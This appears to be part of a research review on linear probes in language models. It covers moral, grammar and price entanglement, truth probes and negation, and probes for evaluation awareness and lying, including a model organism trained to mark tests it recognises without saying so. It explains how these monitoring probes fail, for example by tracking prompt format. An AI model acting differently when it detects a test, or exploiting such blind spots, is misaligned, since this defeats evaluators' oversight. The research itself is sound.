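| Step-by-step reasoning | 0 | 4 |

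The definition of price included an instruction to ignore "any moral or emotional connotations". Adding this definition reduced OLMo's correlation between price and morality from .89 to .01. Examples alone had the same effect, which suggests that OLMo had misinterpreted the original question. The price correlation was more persistent in Qwen2.5 7B, where reasoning left it at .68 but reduced the grammar correlation from .48 to .16.

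Cruel sentences and ungrammatical ones are both rarer than ordinary prose, so a model might rate both lower because they are unusual. The team tested this with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity correlated at −.59 with grammar ratings but only −.15 with moral ratings. On sentences rewritten to have the same perplexity at every level of grammaticality, moral and grammar ratings still correlated at .40, so rarity is not the main cause of the correlation between them.

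### Building the three directions

The team built one direction each for morality, grammar and price from the model's activations. For each direction, they took 48 contrasting pairs that don't appear in the test sets and computed the difference between the two sides' mean activations at the last token.

| Direction | High example | Low example |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | smuggling clean water into a war-torn city | setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami |
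| Grammar | I go to the store everyday | I goes to the store everyday |
| Price | Fabergé egg | plastic Easter egg |

The published grammar pairs are true minimal pairs about football, homework and pizza. Both sentences in each pair are morally neutral, so the grammar direction cannot pick up morality from a correlation in the training data, as Klein's service probes did with food. It can still pick up morality if the network's directions for grammar and morality overlap. An average over 48 pairs also has some random error, which could align the direction slightly with morality by chance. Because the test sentences differ enormously in morality, even a slight alignment could affect the scores.

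The moral pairs are much less closely matched. The heroes rescue children and strangers, while the villains release nanobots, engineer viruses and fake a declaration of war. The difference between the two averages therefore includes subject matter and emotional tone as well as morality.

The team checked the directions on other material. They compared scores on the moral direction with human ratings of 464 scenarios from five earlier papers. They also tested whether the grammar direction separates corrected from uncorrected sentences, and whether the price direction tracks the prices of 98 separate objects. For discriminant evidence, they compared all three directions with animal size, the temperature of American states and the wetness of different kinds of weather. This test is easy to pass because there is little reason to expect a moral direction to track animal size. It can detect a direction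 that responds to magnitude in general, but it can't detect one that responds to tone.

### Grammar and price scores that follow morality

On the grammar set, the correlation between the moral and grammar projections in Qwen2.5 7B peaked at .75, at layer 21. The moral scores depended on morality but not significantly on the number of errors. The grammar scores depended on both, and more on morality. The paper gives two different estimates of the effect of morality, which imply that morality explained between 1.4 and 3.1 times as much of the variation in the grammar scores as grammar did.

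For Gemma-2 9B at layer 20, the tables conflict on whether the grammar score responds to the number of errors. One shows a strong response (F = 46, where a value near 1 means no effect), and another shows none (F = 0.7). If the second is right, the direction doesn't measure grammar on these sentences, and its correlation with morality is not evidence about how the model represents grammar.

The price direction has the same weakness. At layer 9 of Qwen2.5 7B, morality had a large effect on the price score (F = 74), while the object's actual price tier had a small, non-significant one (F = 2.5). Moral and price projections correlated at .37 in the early layers, but at −.80 at layer 17. At that layer, a sentence about donating a kidney scores as *cheaper* than one about selling fake medicine, although the model's ratings put them in the opposite order. Gemma and Mistral showed similar reversals,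 with correlations of −.47 and −.56. This change of sign would be unexpected if morality and price shared a single sense of "good".

The original price examples included brand names, so the direction might have captured fame instead of price. The team rebuilt it from generic descriptions, changing "Banksy painting" to "famous painting", for example. The new direction still correlated with morality, with peaks of .78 in Qwen, .95 in Gemma and .38 in Mistral, which makes fame an unlikely explanation. But at the layer where Gemma reached .95, the original direction's correlation with morality was only .15, and the cosine between the two directions was .18. Two reasonable ways of building a price probe therefore gave very different results at that layer.

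### Reversing the moral direction

The team tested whether moral information affects the answers by ablating the moral direction at one layer, for every token, while the models gave their ratings. In one version they removed the component along the direction, and in another, which they call double ablation, they reversed it.

Ablating the moral direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the model's agreement with human ratings of the 464 scenarios from .92 to .68. Grammar ratings became more accurate. The correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from .20 to .55 at the best layer, still below the .78 that the model achieved for the objects alone. A change counted as significant only if it differed from the change in a control task, rating the sizes of animals, so general disruption doesn't explain the pattern.

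The team preferred double ablation because its effects were more consistent and selective. One likely reason is that correlation ignores scale. Suppose the network holds the moral score *m* along two directions, and its answer adds them:

answer = 0.6m + 0.4m

Removing the first direction leaves 0.4m. The differences between good and bad acts shrink, but the scenarios keep their order, and without noise the correlation with human ratings would not change. Reversing the first direction gives −0.6m + 0.4m = −0.2m, which reverses the order. Reversal can thus produce a large effect where removal produces almost none. Later layers may also rebuild a removed component, whereas a reversed component gives them misleading information.

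This makes the results of double ablation harder to interpret. Reversal adds a false moral signal that opposes any remaining copies of the true one, rather than deleting morality. The price ratings may have improved because the two signals cancelled, not because the model stopped using morality. A stronger reversal might then overshoot, making the model rate objects near good deeds as cheap. Reporting the size and sign of the correlation between the new price ratings and morality would show whether this happens. The remaining agreement of .68 also suggests that plenty of moral information survives outside the ablated direction.

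Reversing the other two directions gave less clear results. Reversing the grammar direction made grammar ratings worse, as expected, but improved moral ratings at some layers, even though grammar had shown no influence on those ratings. Reversing the price direction had no consistent effect on price ratings. The team attributes this to the low starting correlation, which could not fall much further, but the result would be the same if the direction barely encoded price.

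### Morality or emotional tone?

Claude Opus 4.8 rated the original sentences for morality and emotional tone, and the two sets of ratings correlated almost perfectly, at 1.00. For example, donating a kidney is pleasant to read about, while abandoning children is unpleasant. The models might therefore be scoring sentences lower for being unpleasant, not for describing wrongdoing. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* identifies a set of emotional but morally neutral sentences as the control that would settle the same doubt about its own directions.

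Cho's team built such a set by writing 17 scenes without moral content, ranging from sinking into a hot bath at the end of a cold day to finding a rotting rat behind a cupboard. They repeated the original design, with four levels of grammar or four background objects for each scene. The models rated pleasantness together with grammar or price. If tone had caused the original effects, these sentences should have reproduced them.

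| Model | Grammar with tone | Grammar with morality | Price with tone | Price with morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | .21 | .48 | .85 | .73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .10 | .39 | .11 | .57 |
| Qwen3 8B | | | .82 | .67 |
| Gemma-3 4B | .29 | .45 | .83 | .89 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | .04 | .41 | .06 | .89 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | | | .49 | .46 |

For grammar, the correlation with tone was weaker than the correlation with morality in all 11 affected models, with means of .18 and .37, and was significant only in Gemma-3 4B. The team concludes that moral content drives the grammar effect and tone does not. That's a little too strong, because the correlation with tone was positive in all 11 models, so tone probably makes a small contribution. The neutral scenes may also be milder than the moral ones. A dead rat is nasty, but less distressing than an attack planned "to maximize casualties", and a narrower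 range of tone would tend to lower the correlation.

Tone was significant for price ratings in 8 of the 19 affected models. Three models followed tone more closely than morality: Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5.4 Nano. Qwen2.5 7B, which has the most detailed ablation results, gave price ratings that correlated at .85 with the pleasantness of scenes with no moral content, so it is premature to say that it confuses moral and economic value. OLMo is the clearest case of that confusion, although its sensitivity to the wording of the question weakens the evidence.

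Neutral scenes can't be used to test how tone matters when morality varies too, so the team wrote further sets that pair pleasant events with immoral acts and unpleasant events with moral ones. In one scene, a market trader has a terrible morning but runs after an old man who overpaid by twenty to return the money. In the matching scene, a tour bus brings a crowd, and the trader sells out by noon and keeps the old man's overpayment. Claude Opus 4.8 rated both scenes 5.0 for tone, but rated the first 7.0 for morality and the second 2.8. The price set does the same with a hospital worker who either takes the blame for a wrong dose after an exhausting shift or lets a colleague take it after an easy one.

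This lowered the correlation between tone and morality from 1.00 to .57 in the grammar set and .67 in the price set. These correlations are still high, so the team also calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of each rating that is predictable from tone.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Correlation | With tone removed |
|---|---|---|
| Morality and grammar ratings | .38 | .30 |
| Morality and price ratings | .45 | .46 |

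Both effects remained significant. The price result is hard to reconcile with the .85 from the neutral scenes. Perhaps the model responds to both tone and morality, and the tone of these longer stories is too mixed to have much influence.

Claude Opus 4.8 rated tone in place of people. Its ratings of the original sentences closely matched people's for morality and grammar, but that doesn't validate its ratings of tone. The stories also balance the tone of the act against that of the scene's opening, so the act keeps its own tone. Running after the old man is still heart-warming, and in both published stories the act comes last. For a model that gives more weight to the end of a story, good acts would still go with a pleasant tone.

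These controls also cover only ratings, so they don't show whether the moral *direction* responds to tone. It probably does, because its training pairs are loosely matched. Projecting the hot bath and dead rat examples onto the direction would be a simple test.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) kept the act fixed and added an emotion, such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" before a sentence about buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one. On a seven-point scale, positive emotions raised Qwen3 8B's moral ratings by 1.21 on average and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash moved much less, and human raters showed no systematic shift. A moral rating can thus be independent of grammar and price, as in *Value Entanglement*, and still depend on emotional tone. Remorse was an exception among the negative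 emotions and made acts more acceptable. This makes sense if regret reflects well on the person, but then the edit has changed the moral content as well as the tone.

### An impure probe or a model that mixes concepts

Suppose a network represents grammar along *u* and morality along *v*. A grammar probe scores sentences along its own direction, θ, while the model rates grammar using another direction, *r*. The probe is impure if θ · v is not zero, and the model mixes the concepts if r · v is not zero. Either can happen without the other, and the probe's scores can only show whether the probe is impure.

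| Observation | Only the probe is impure | The model mixes the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's grammar scores follow morality | Yes | Likely |
| The model's own grammar ratings follow morality | No | Yes |
| Weakening the moral signal improves grammar ratings | No | Yes |

The ratings are the best evidence because they don't depend on a probe. Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5 7B mixes morality into its grammar ratings. But a model's grammar direction can reflect morality even when its grammar ratings barely do. In Mistral-Small 24B and Qwen3 14B, morality significantly affected the grammar projections, but the correlation between grammar ratings and morality was only .13 and .11. Someone who looked only at the activations would have concluded that all three models confuse grammar with morality.

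The same caution applies to embedding models, which give no ratings. The team built directions for OpenAI's embedding model from contrasting phrases such as "well written" and "poorly written". Scores on the grammar direction correlated at .68 with people's moral ratings and only .14 with their grammar ratings. The team suggests that newer models may still confuse the concepts internally even when they distinguish them in their answers. The low correlation with grammar ratings is more direct evidence that the probe measures grammar poorly.

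Ablating the moral direction adds some evidence that Qwen2.5 7B mixes the concepts, because it improved the model's grammar and price ratings. Something along that direction was interfering with those ratings, although the experiment can't show how much of it was morality and how much was tone. The fall in moral accuracy would not be enough evidence by itself. Kumar and colleagues showed that removing an impure direction can damage other features, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that the network was using the concept the direction is named after, whereas accidental damage is much less likely to improve other ratings.

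If Qwen2.5 7B can give nearly unbiased grammar ratings after reasoning through a sentence step by step, it must have largely unbiased information about the errors. The confusion then arises in how it forms a quick answer, not from having a single representation for moral and grammatical goodness. Reasoning hardly helped with price, so the confusion there may still lie in the representations themselves.

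A better grammar probe could test this inside the network. The grammar direction came from neutral sentences, so nothing in its training made it insensitive to morality. One could instead fit a logistic regression to correct and incorrect sentences about both good and bad acts, then test it on new actions. If its scores no longer varied with morality, the network would have a separate representation of grammar that the first probe had missed. If the scores of every such probe still varied with morality, the choice of direction would be a much less likely explanation for the overlap.

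## Truth and test-awareness probes: negation and prompt format

A truth probe is easier to check than a wrongness probe because whether Paris is in France doesn't depend on anyone's values, and adding "not" to the sentence reverses its truth while changing little else. Researchers also know where a prompt came from, which helps them check probes for test awareness, a model's recognition that a prompt belongs to an evaluation rather than an ordinary user's conversation. Developers look for test awareness because test results would be misleading if a model behaved well only during tests. Early probes for both concepts were accurate on data where a correlated feature was enough to predict the label, and later researchers built data to separate the concept from that feature.

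### Truth and the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a truth probe designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. They trained the probe, a small neural network that read activations from LLaMA 30B, on true and false statements about six subjects, such as animals and cities. It correctly classified 81 to 83% of statements about a seventh subject, science, but only 37 to 41% of negated science statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing.

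Accuracy below 50% on negated sentences suggests that the probe relied on a feature that correlates with truth in plain sentences but with falsehood in negated ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark propose that this feature could be "close association", since Paris and France go together whether or not the sentence contains "not". For plain statements about cities, the probability that LLaMA-2 70B assigned to the text had a correlation of 0.85 with truth. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in".

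Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described the problem with an equation. The activations for a statement are approximately

h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P does so in plain statements but points from true to false in negated ones.

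| Statement | τ (truth) | p (polarity) | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is 1 exactly when the city and the country belong together, so in simple statements like these t_P may well represent Marks and Tegmark's close association. In statements without negation, τ and τp are always equal, so a probe trained only on such statements cannot learn to distinguish truth from association.

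A difference-of-means probe trained only on plain statements has the direction t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is

2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The gap is zero if the two vectors are equally long. If t_P is longer, false statements score higher on average than true ones. When the training data has equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the t_P terms cancel and the direction is t_G alone, similar to how balanced reviews removed most of the food effect from Klein's service probes.

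The equation may also explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's own remedy did so little. They added 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the plain science statements, but the new probes still classified only 53 to 60% of the negated science statements correctly. The 550 negated statements made up about 3% of the training data, which would leave 93% of t_P in the direction of a difference-of-means probe. Their probe was a neural network, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but the training data was clearly still far from balanced between plain and negated statements.

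Bürger and colleagues trained probes on equal numbers of plain and negated statements and tested them on new topics. Ordinary logistic regression reached 94.5% accuracy and their own method, which estimates t_G explicitly, reached 93.9%, so the data mattered more than the type of probe. The gap was larger on unfamiliar material. On statements joined by "and" or "or", logistic regression reached 70% and their method 75%. On lies and honest answers that a Llama model produced in role-plays, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem, logistic regression reached 79% and their method 95%.

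Balancing affirmative and negated statements removes only the correlates that reverse with negation. After Bürger and colleagues removed both vectors from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, apparently by using features specific to that topic. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe trained on both polarities can perform poorly in chats, since its training data contained only bare statements.

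Results also depend on the model. In LLaMA-2 13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in the 70B version they separated in the same direction for both. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise proposes that transfer to negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe, although it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a lenient threshold. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate "is true" and "is false" directions in 16 models and found that they were not exact opposites, so even a large model may not represent truth along a single line.

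### Harmful statements and their negations

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used opposite polarity to study harmful beliefs, which are closer to morality. They started from Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that trains a probe without labels. CCS presents each statement twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and gives the two versions scores between 0 and 1. Training minimises

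(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is smallest when the two scores add up to 1. The second is smallest when either score is 0, so it penalizes a probe that scores everything 0.5.

The team's polarity-aware version applies CCS to pairs with one safe and one harmful statement. In some pairs, the two statements are worded differently, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". A second dataset contains only pairs that differ by a negation. The word "not" appears in 53% of its harmful statements and 48% of its safe ones, so the word barely helps identify the harmful statement.

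Each pair has four scores. S_yes is the score of the safe statement followed by "Yes", H_no is the score of the harmful one followed by "No", and so on. Two metrics describe how well the four fit together:

polar consistency = ½[(S_yes − H_no)² + (S_no − H_yes)²] × sign(S_yes − H_yes) × sign(H_no − S_no)

contradiction index = S_yes × H_yes + S_no × H_no

A consistent probe scores agreement with the safe statement about the same as disagreement with the harmful one, so the squared differences in polar consistency are small. Polar consistency is negative if the "Yes" scores favour one statement and the "No" scores favour the other. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first three rows below are illustrations from the paper, and the last shows a probe that has learned nothing.

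| The probe… | S_yes | S_no | H_yes | H_no | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| scores everything 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The ideal polar consistency is 0, but a useless probe also scores 0. Neither polar consistency nor the contradiction index distinguishes a probe that accepts safe statements from one that accepts harmful ones, so both should be read alongside the probe's accuracy. In the larger models, layers with at least 75% accuracy had a median contradiction index of 0.41, closer to the useless probe's 0.50 than to the 0.17 in the first row.

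As a control, the team replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so that "Women are not fit to lead" would become "Women are ttt fit to lead". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. The two main datasets differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 on the same metrics. The metrics therefore depend heavily on "not". Since the word is about equally common on both sides, a probe that separates the negated pairs must be using how "not" combines with the rest of the sentence. An ordinary word such as "now" would make a cleaner control, because "ttt" also turns the sentence into nonsense.

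The control can't show that the probe detects *harm* rather than falsehood. "Women are not fit to lead" is both harmful and false, its opposite is both safe and true, and Burns and colleagues designed CCS to find truth. Separating harm from falsehood would require safe false statements, such as "Tulips are fish", and cruel remarks that are true.

### Ordinary requests in benchmark format

Researchers usually train test-awareness probes on benchmark questions and real user requests. The two differ in purpose, but also in layout, because many benchmark questions come with lettered options and few users write that way. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed purpose with format to get four kinds of prompt:

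- questions from three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic;
- the opening lines of conversations from MuTual, a benchmark of dialogue reasoning, as tests in free form;
- first messages that users had sent to a chatbot;
- the same kind of user message, rewritten by a language model as a benchmark question.

The standard probe learned only from the first and third kinds, with 1,076 length-matched prompts of each. The paired probe learned from all four, so format no longer predicted purpose. Both were logistic regressions on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows how many prompts each probe labelled as tests.

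| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | test | free | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | ordinary use | free | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user messages | ordinary use | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's labels matched prompt format almost perfectly, even where format and purpose disagreed. Results were similar at every layer Devbunova reports. Rewriting user messages in an academic style without changing the layout left almost all of them classified as ordinary use, so tone does not explain the result. Some rewrites in an early batch included answers to the questions by mistake, and the probe labelled 55 to 70% of that batch as tests. Removing the answers raised the figure to about 94%, so they had been hiding part of the format effect.

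The success of paired training is less convincing. Each kind of test prompt comes from its own source, so the paired probe could learn to recognise MuTual and the three benchmarks without detecting their purpose. Its perfect score on MuTual is suspicious, because the first line of a conversation gives a model little reason to suspect a test. The probe labelled none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although people wrote those prompts to test models. Holding out a whole source, as Shi did with framings of moral questions, would show whether paired training had taught the probe anything more general.

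Format may also be part of the concept of a test. Most people would take a user's question for an exam question if four lettered options were added, and a model that recognised tests well could do the same. The 94.5% therefore shows that the standard probe misclassifies where prompts come from, but the probe might still correctly detect whether the model takes them for tests.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied a similar confound in probes for types of reasoning. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deduction, one for induction and one for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe on Qwen3-14B identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy. They then used regression to remove the part of the activations predictable from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length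 of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

This fall was inevitable because all the deductive questions came from one benchmark, all the inductive ones from another and all the abductive ones from a third, so removing the source also removed the label. After the regression, the three groups have almost identical average activations, so a linear probe can barely separate them. The same would happen in a network that represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. Klein's erasure of food avoided this problem because the reviews included both good food with bad service and bad food with good service.

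Another figure in the paper looks wrong. The abductive questions have two options and the others have four, so the number of options alone should allow 67% accuracy, but the team reports 33.3%. Their steering experiment provides some independent evidence. Steering towards a type of reasoning scored 40.0% on their measure of recovered accuracy, while random directions of the same strength averaged 31.7%. The reported p-value of 0.286 means that five of the 20 random directions did at least as well. This is a weak null result, and the paper's title is stronger than the experiments justify. The experiments do show that the usual data can't distinguish format from reasoning, so the 100% figure is not evidence for either.

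### One concept, 36 directions

Some test-awareness probes use no benchmark questions in training. Researchers write one prompt that announces a test and another that announces ordinary use, put the same tasks after both, and take the difference between the two sets of average activations. This cancels out the shared tasks but leaves differences caused by the wording of the announcements. Groups that compared scores from these probes across models disagreed about whether the scores rise or fall with model size.

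Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, obtained both answers from one experiment. Noël wrote six announcements of each kind and combined them in all 36 ways, keeping the task text identical. Noël then tested how well each direction separated 400 other prompts, scoring it by how far the AUROC was from 0.5 at the layer where that distance was largest. The table shows three directions in four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. All three use the same test announcement, which describes a trial watched by human supervisors.

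| Announcement of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
| An app is passing on users' requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A person is chatting in private | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Of the 36 correlations, one for each combination, 21 were positive and 15 negative. Each was based on only four models, so these results could be accidents of the 400 test prompts. To check, Noël split the prompts into halves and computed the trend for each combination on both. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the variation comes from the announcements. Two other model families also produced both positive and negative correlations.

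The directions also differed between announcements. Two directions from the same announcements but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different announcements averaged 0.37. Some of this difference is legitimate, since a safety exercise and a public leaderboard are different kinds of test. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the announcements, and averaging over many announcements would bring out that common part.

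To see how many announcements a comparison needs, Noël used a formula from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach helped to develop after his work on construct validity:

reliability = V_m / (V_m + V_ma/k + V_mi/n + V_r/(kn))

V_m is the variance between models. V_ma measures how much the differences between models change with the announcement, V_mi measures how much they change with the test items, and V_r is the remainder. The number of announcements is *k*, and the number of sets of items is *n*. V_ma was 13 times as large as V_mi, so adding items reduces the smaller of these two sources of error. With one announcement, the reliability was 0.018, and unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited announcements would raise it to 0.541, still below the conventional threshold of 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine announcements would be enough if models differ as much as published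 scores suggest.

The 400 test prompts have the flaw that Devbunova identified. The positive ones are multiple-choice questions and the negative ones are real requests, and a classifier using word counts separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built directions from shuffled labels, which carry no information about tests, and these directions reached 70 to 116% of the scores an earlier study published for the same models.

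A prompt's wording affects a probe less when it is the same on both sides of the contrast. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a lie probe that reads a model's activations while the model answers a follow-up question about its last message. The same question follows lies and honest answers, so its wording contributes little to the difference between them. Median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for probes trained with "Did you lie", 0.79 with "Were you being honest" and 0.79 with "Was the answer you just gave truthful". For a wrongness probe, this would favour asking the same question about wrong and innocent acts over comparing a prompt about wrongdoing with a prompt about something else.

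### Checking probes against a known answer

A prompt's origin is a poor label for test awareness, because a model can miss a real test or mistake a user's question for one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) also compared a probe with what the models said in their responses. The probe was a direction derived from 16 pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six models, it separated user requests from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Another language model then rated how clearly each response showed awareness of a test. These ratings barely correlated with the probe's scores (below 0.19 at every layer). But at least 93.9% of each model's responses got the lowest rating, so there was little variation for the scores to correlate with,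 and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model that supplies the missing label by adding the sign § to an answer whenever it recognises a test. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that do this. Further training on edited examples taught the model to keep the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning.

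The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, in 14.8% of answers to real user requests from the WildChat collection, and in 5.0% of answers to HarmBench. When the instructions said that the conversation was an evaluation, the HarmBench rate rose to 94.3%. When they said it was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset, including MMLU, so the sign depends on more than format. It marks a narrow kind of test awareness. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as looking like test questions (correlation 0.42), but not on those where it had suspected a hidden motive (−0.09). Telling the model that it was in real use left the MMLU rate at 98.3%, so the sign may partly depend on the word "evaluation".

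The team built ten linear probes on the original model, which had never learned the sign, and applied them to the new model before it began to reason. Each probe had to predict which prompts *within* a dataset would get the sign, so recognising the dataset did not help. The table compares one of the four probes made from contrasting prompts with the best of the ten, a probe trained on reasoning that mentions tests.

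| AUROC for predicting the sign | Contrasting prompts | Reasoning about tests |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user requests) | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench (recognisable tests) | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers (prompts with signs of a test) | 0.443 | 0.527 |

The best probe had a median of 0.661, and the four made from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. The 0.931 on BBH is probably another format effect, because every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Two more elaborate methods had best medians of 0.717 and 0.632. The first translates activations into likely words, and the second trains another model to answer questions about the activations.

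The probes may have failed because the extra training moved the relevant directions. Refitting the probes on the sign would show whether this happened. They may also have failed because the model recognises some tests only while reasoning. Even so, the experiment gives much better evidence than a probe's accuracy at telling benchmark questions from user requests, since a probe can do that from format alone.

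The same approach might suit a wrongness probe. A model trained to add a sign whenever it judged an act wrong would label its own judgments, so researchers could check the probe without agreeing with them. They would first have to make sure that the sign did not simply follow unpleasant words, for instance by using sentences about helping a child, trapping a child, helping a thief and trapping a thief.

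Donnelly and colleagues also steered the model along the direction from contrasting prompts, which had predicted the sign poorly on WildChat. Adding the direction raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%. A direction can therefore strongly influence an output but predict it poorly, perhaps because differences between prompts along it mostly reflect topic or wording. Heidari and colleagues similarly found that their probe's scores barely predicted which responses would mention a test, but steering towards the test side of the direction made such mentions more common.

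## Moral framing that a probe can read and the model may not use

Some directions for test awareness steered a model well but predicted its output poorly. Conversely, a probe can accurately detect something that has no effect on what the model writes. *Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports such a case for moral framing, meaning whether a story presents an act sympathetically or critically. The paper compares two versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model: the base model, trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned model, trained further to answer users' questions. Probes detected the framing in both, but only the tuned model's verdicts changed with it.

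### One hundred dilemmas, each told three ways

The dilemmas come from two fictional series, *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, with fifty from each. Every dilemma has a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of the same event. In one dilemma, a servant called Hodor dies holding a door shut while others escape. The sympathetic version describes a loyal man who "did not hesitate". In the condemning version, he could not have refused, and the family he served exploits and abandons him.

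The model then has to say whether the actions are justified. The team measured its verdict in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities:

verdict score = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

The shift is the score for the sympathetic version minus the score for the condemning one. Each additional logit multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by about 2.7.

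| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer, sympathetic or condemning | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average shift in verdict (logits) | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% confidence interval for the shift | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Dilemmas in which the shift was towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Highest cosine between the framing and answer directions | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The tuned model's average shift multiplies the odds by nearly 200,000. Some very large shifts raise that average, but even the median shift of 6.83 multiplies the odds by about 900. On average, the tuned model's output strongly favoured "No" after the condemning version (−12) and was close to even after the sympathetic one (+0.1).

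The last row of the table compares the framing direction, which is the difference of means between sympathetic and condemning versions, with the answer direction, along which the output layer separates "Yes" from "No". In the tuned model, the cosine between them peaks at layer 25 of 34. When the team recomputed it with other pairs of words, the peak for "justified" and "unjustified" was only 0.07, hardly above the 0.05 for "north" and "south". The team concluded that the framing direction lines up with evaluative words in general, but the overlap seems to have more to do with the expected answer than with moral vocabulary.

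Nine other tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families also shifted towards "Yes", with average shifts of 3.60 to 17.75 logits. The team tested only one base model, so the contrast between base and tuned models is based on a single pair.

### Copying and removing the difference

The causal tests all used the tuned model. For activation patching, the team ran it on one version of a dilemma and stored the last token's activations at layer 20. They then ran it on another version, overwrote the last token's activations at that layer with the stored ones, and let the remaining layers finish. They measured the result as

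R = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

"Clean" is the verdict score of the run that supplied the activations, "corrupt" is the receiving run's score without the copy, and "patched" is its score with the copy. R is 0 if the copy changes nothing and 1 if it moves the receiving run's score all the way to the supplying run's score.

Suppose the sympathetic version scores 0.1 and the condemning one −12. If copying sympathetic activations into the condemning run raises its score to −5.7, the score has risen by 6.3 out of a gap of 12.1, so R = 6.3/12.1 = 0.52. The actual average was 0.521 for copies in this direction and 0.885 for copies from the condemning run into the sympathetic one. The team suggests that the second kind of copy has a larger effect because the model already tends to answer "No" to these prompts.

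These averages cover the 83 dilemmas in which the two scores differed by at least 2 logits. Raising the minimum to 4 logits leaves 65 dilemmas and lowers the averages to 0.234 and 0.787. If these are simple means, R must have averaged about 1.6 and 1.2 in the 18 excluded dilemmas, which would mean patching overshot. Dividing by a small gap makes the ratio unstable, so the ranking of the two averages is more reliable than their exact values.

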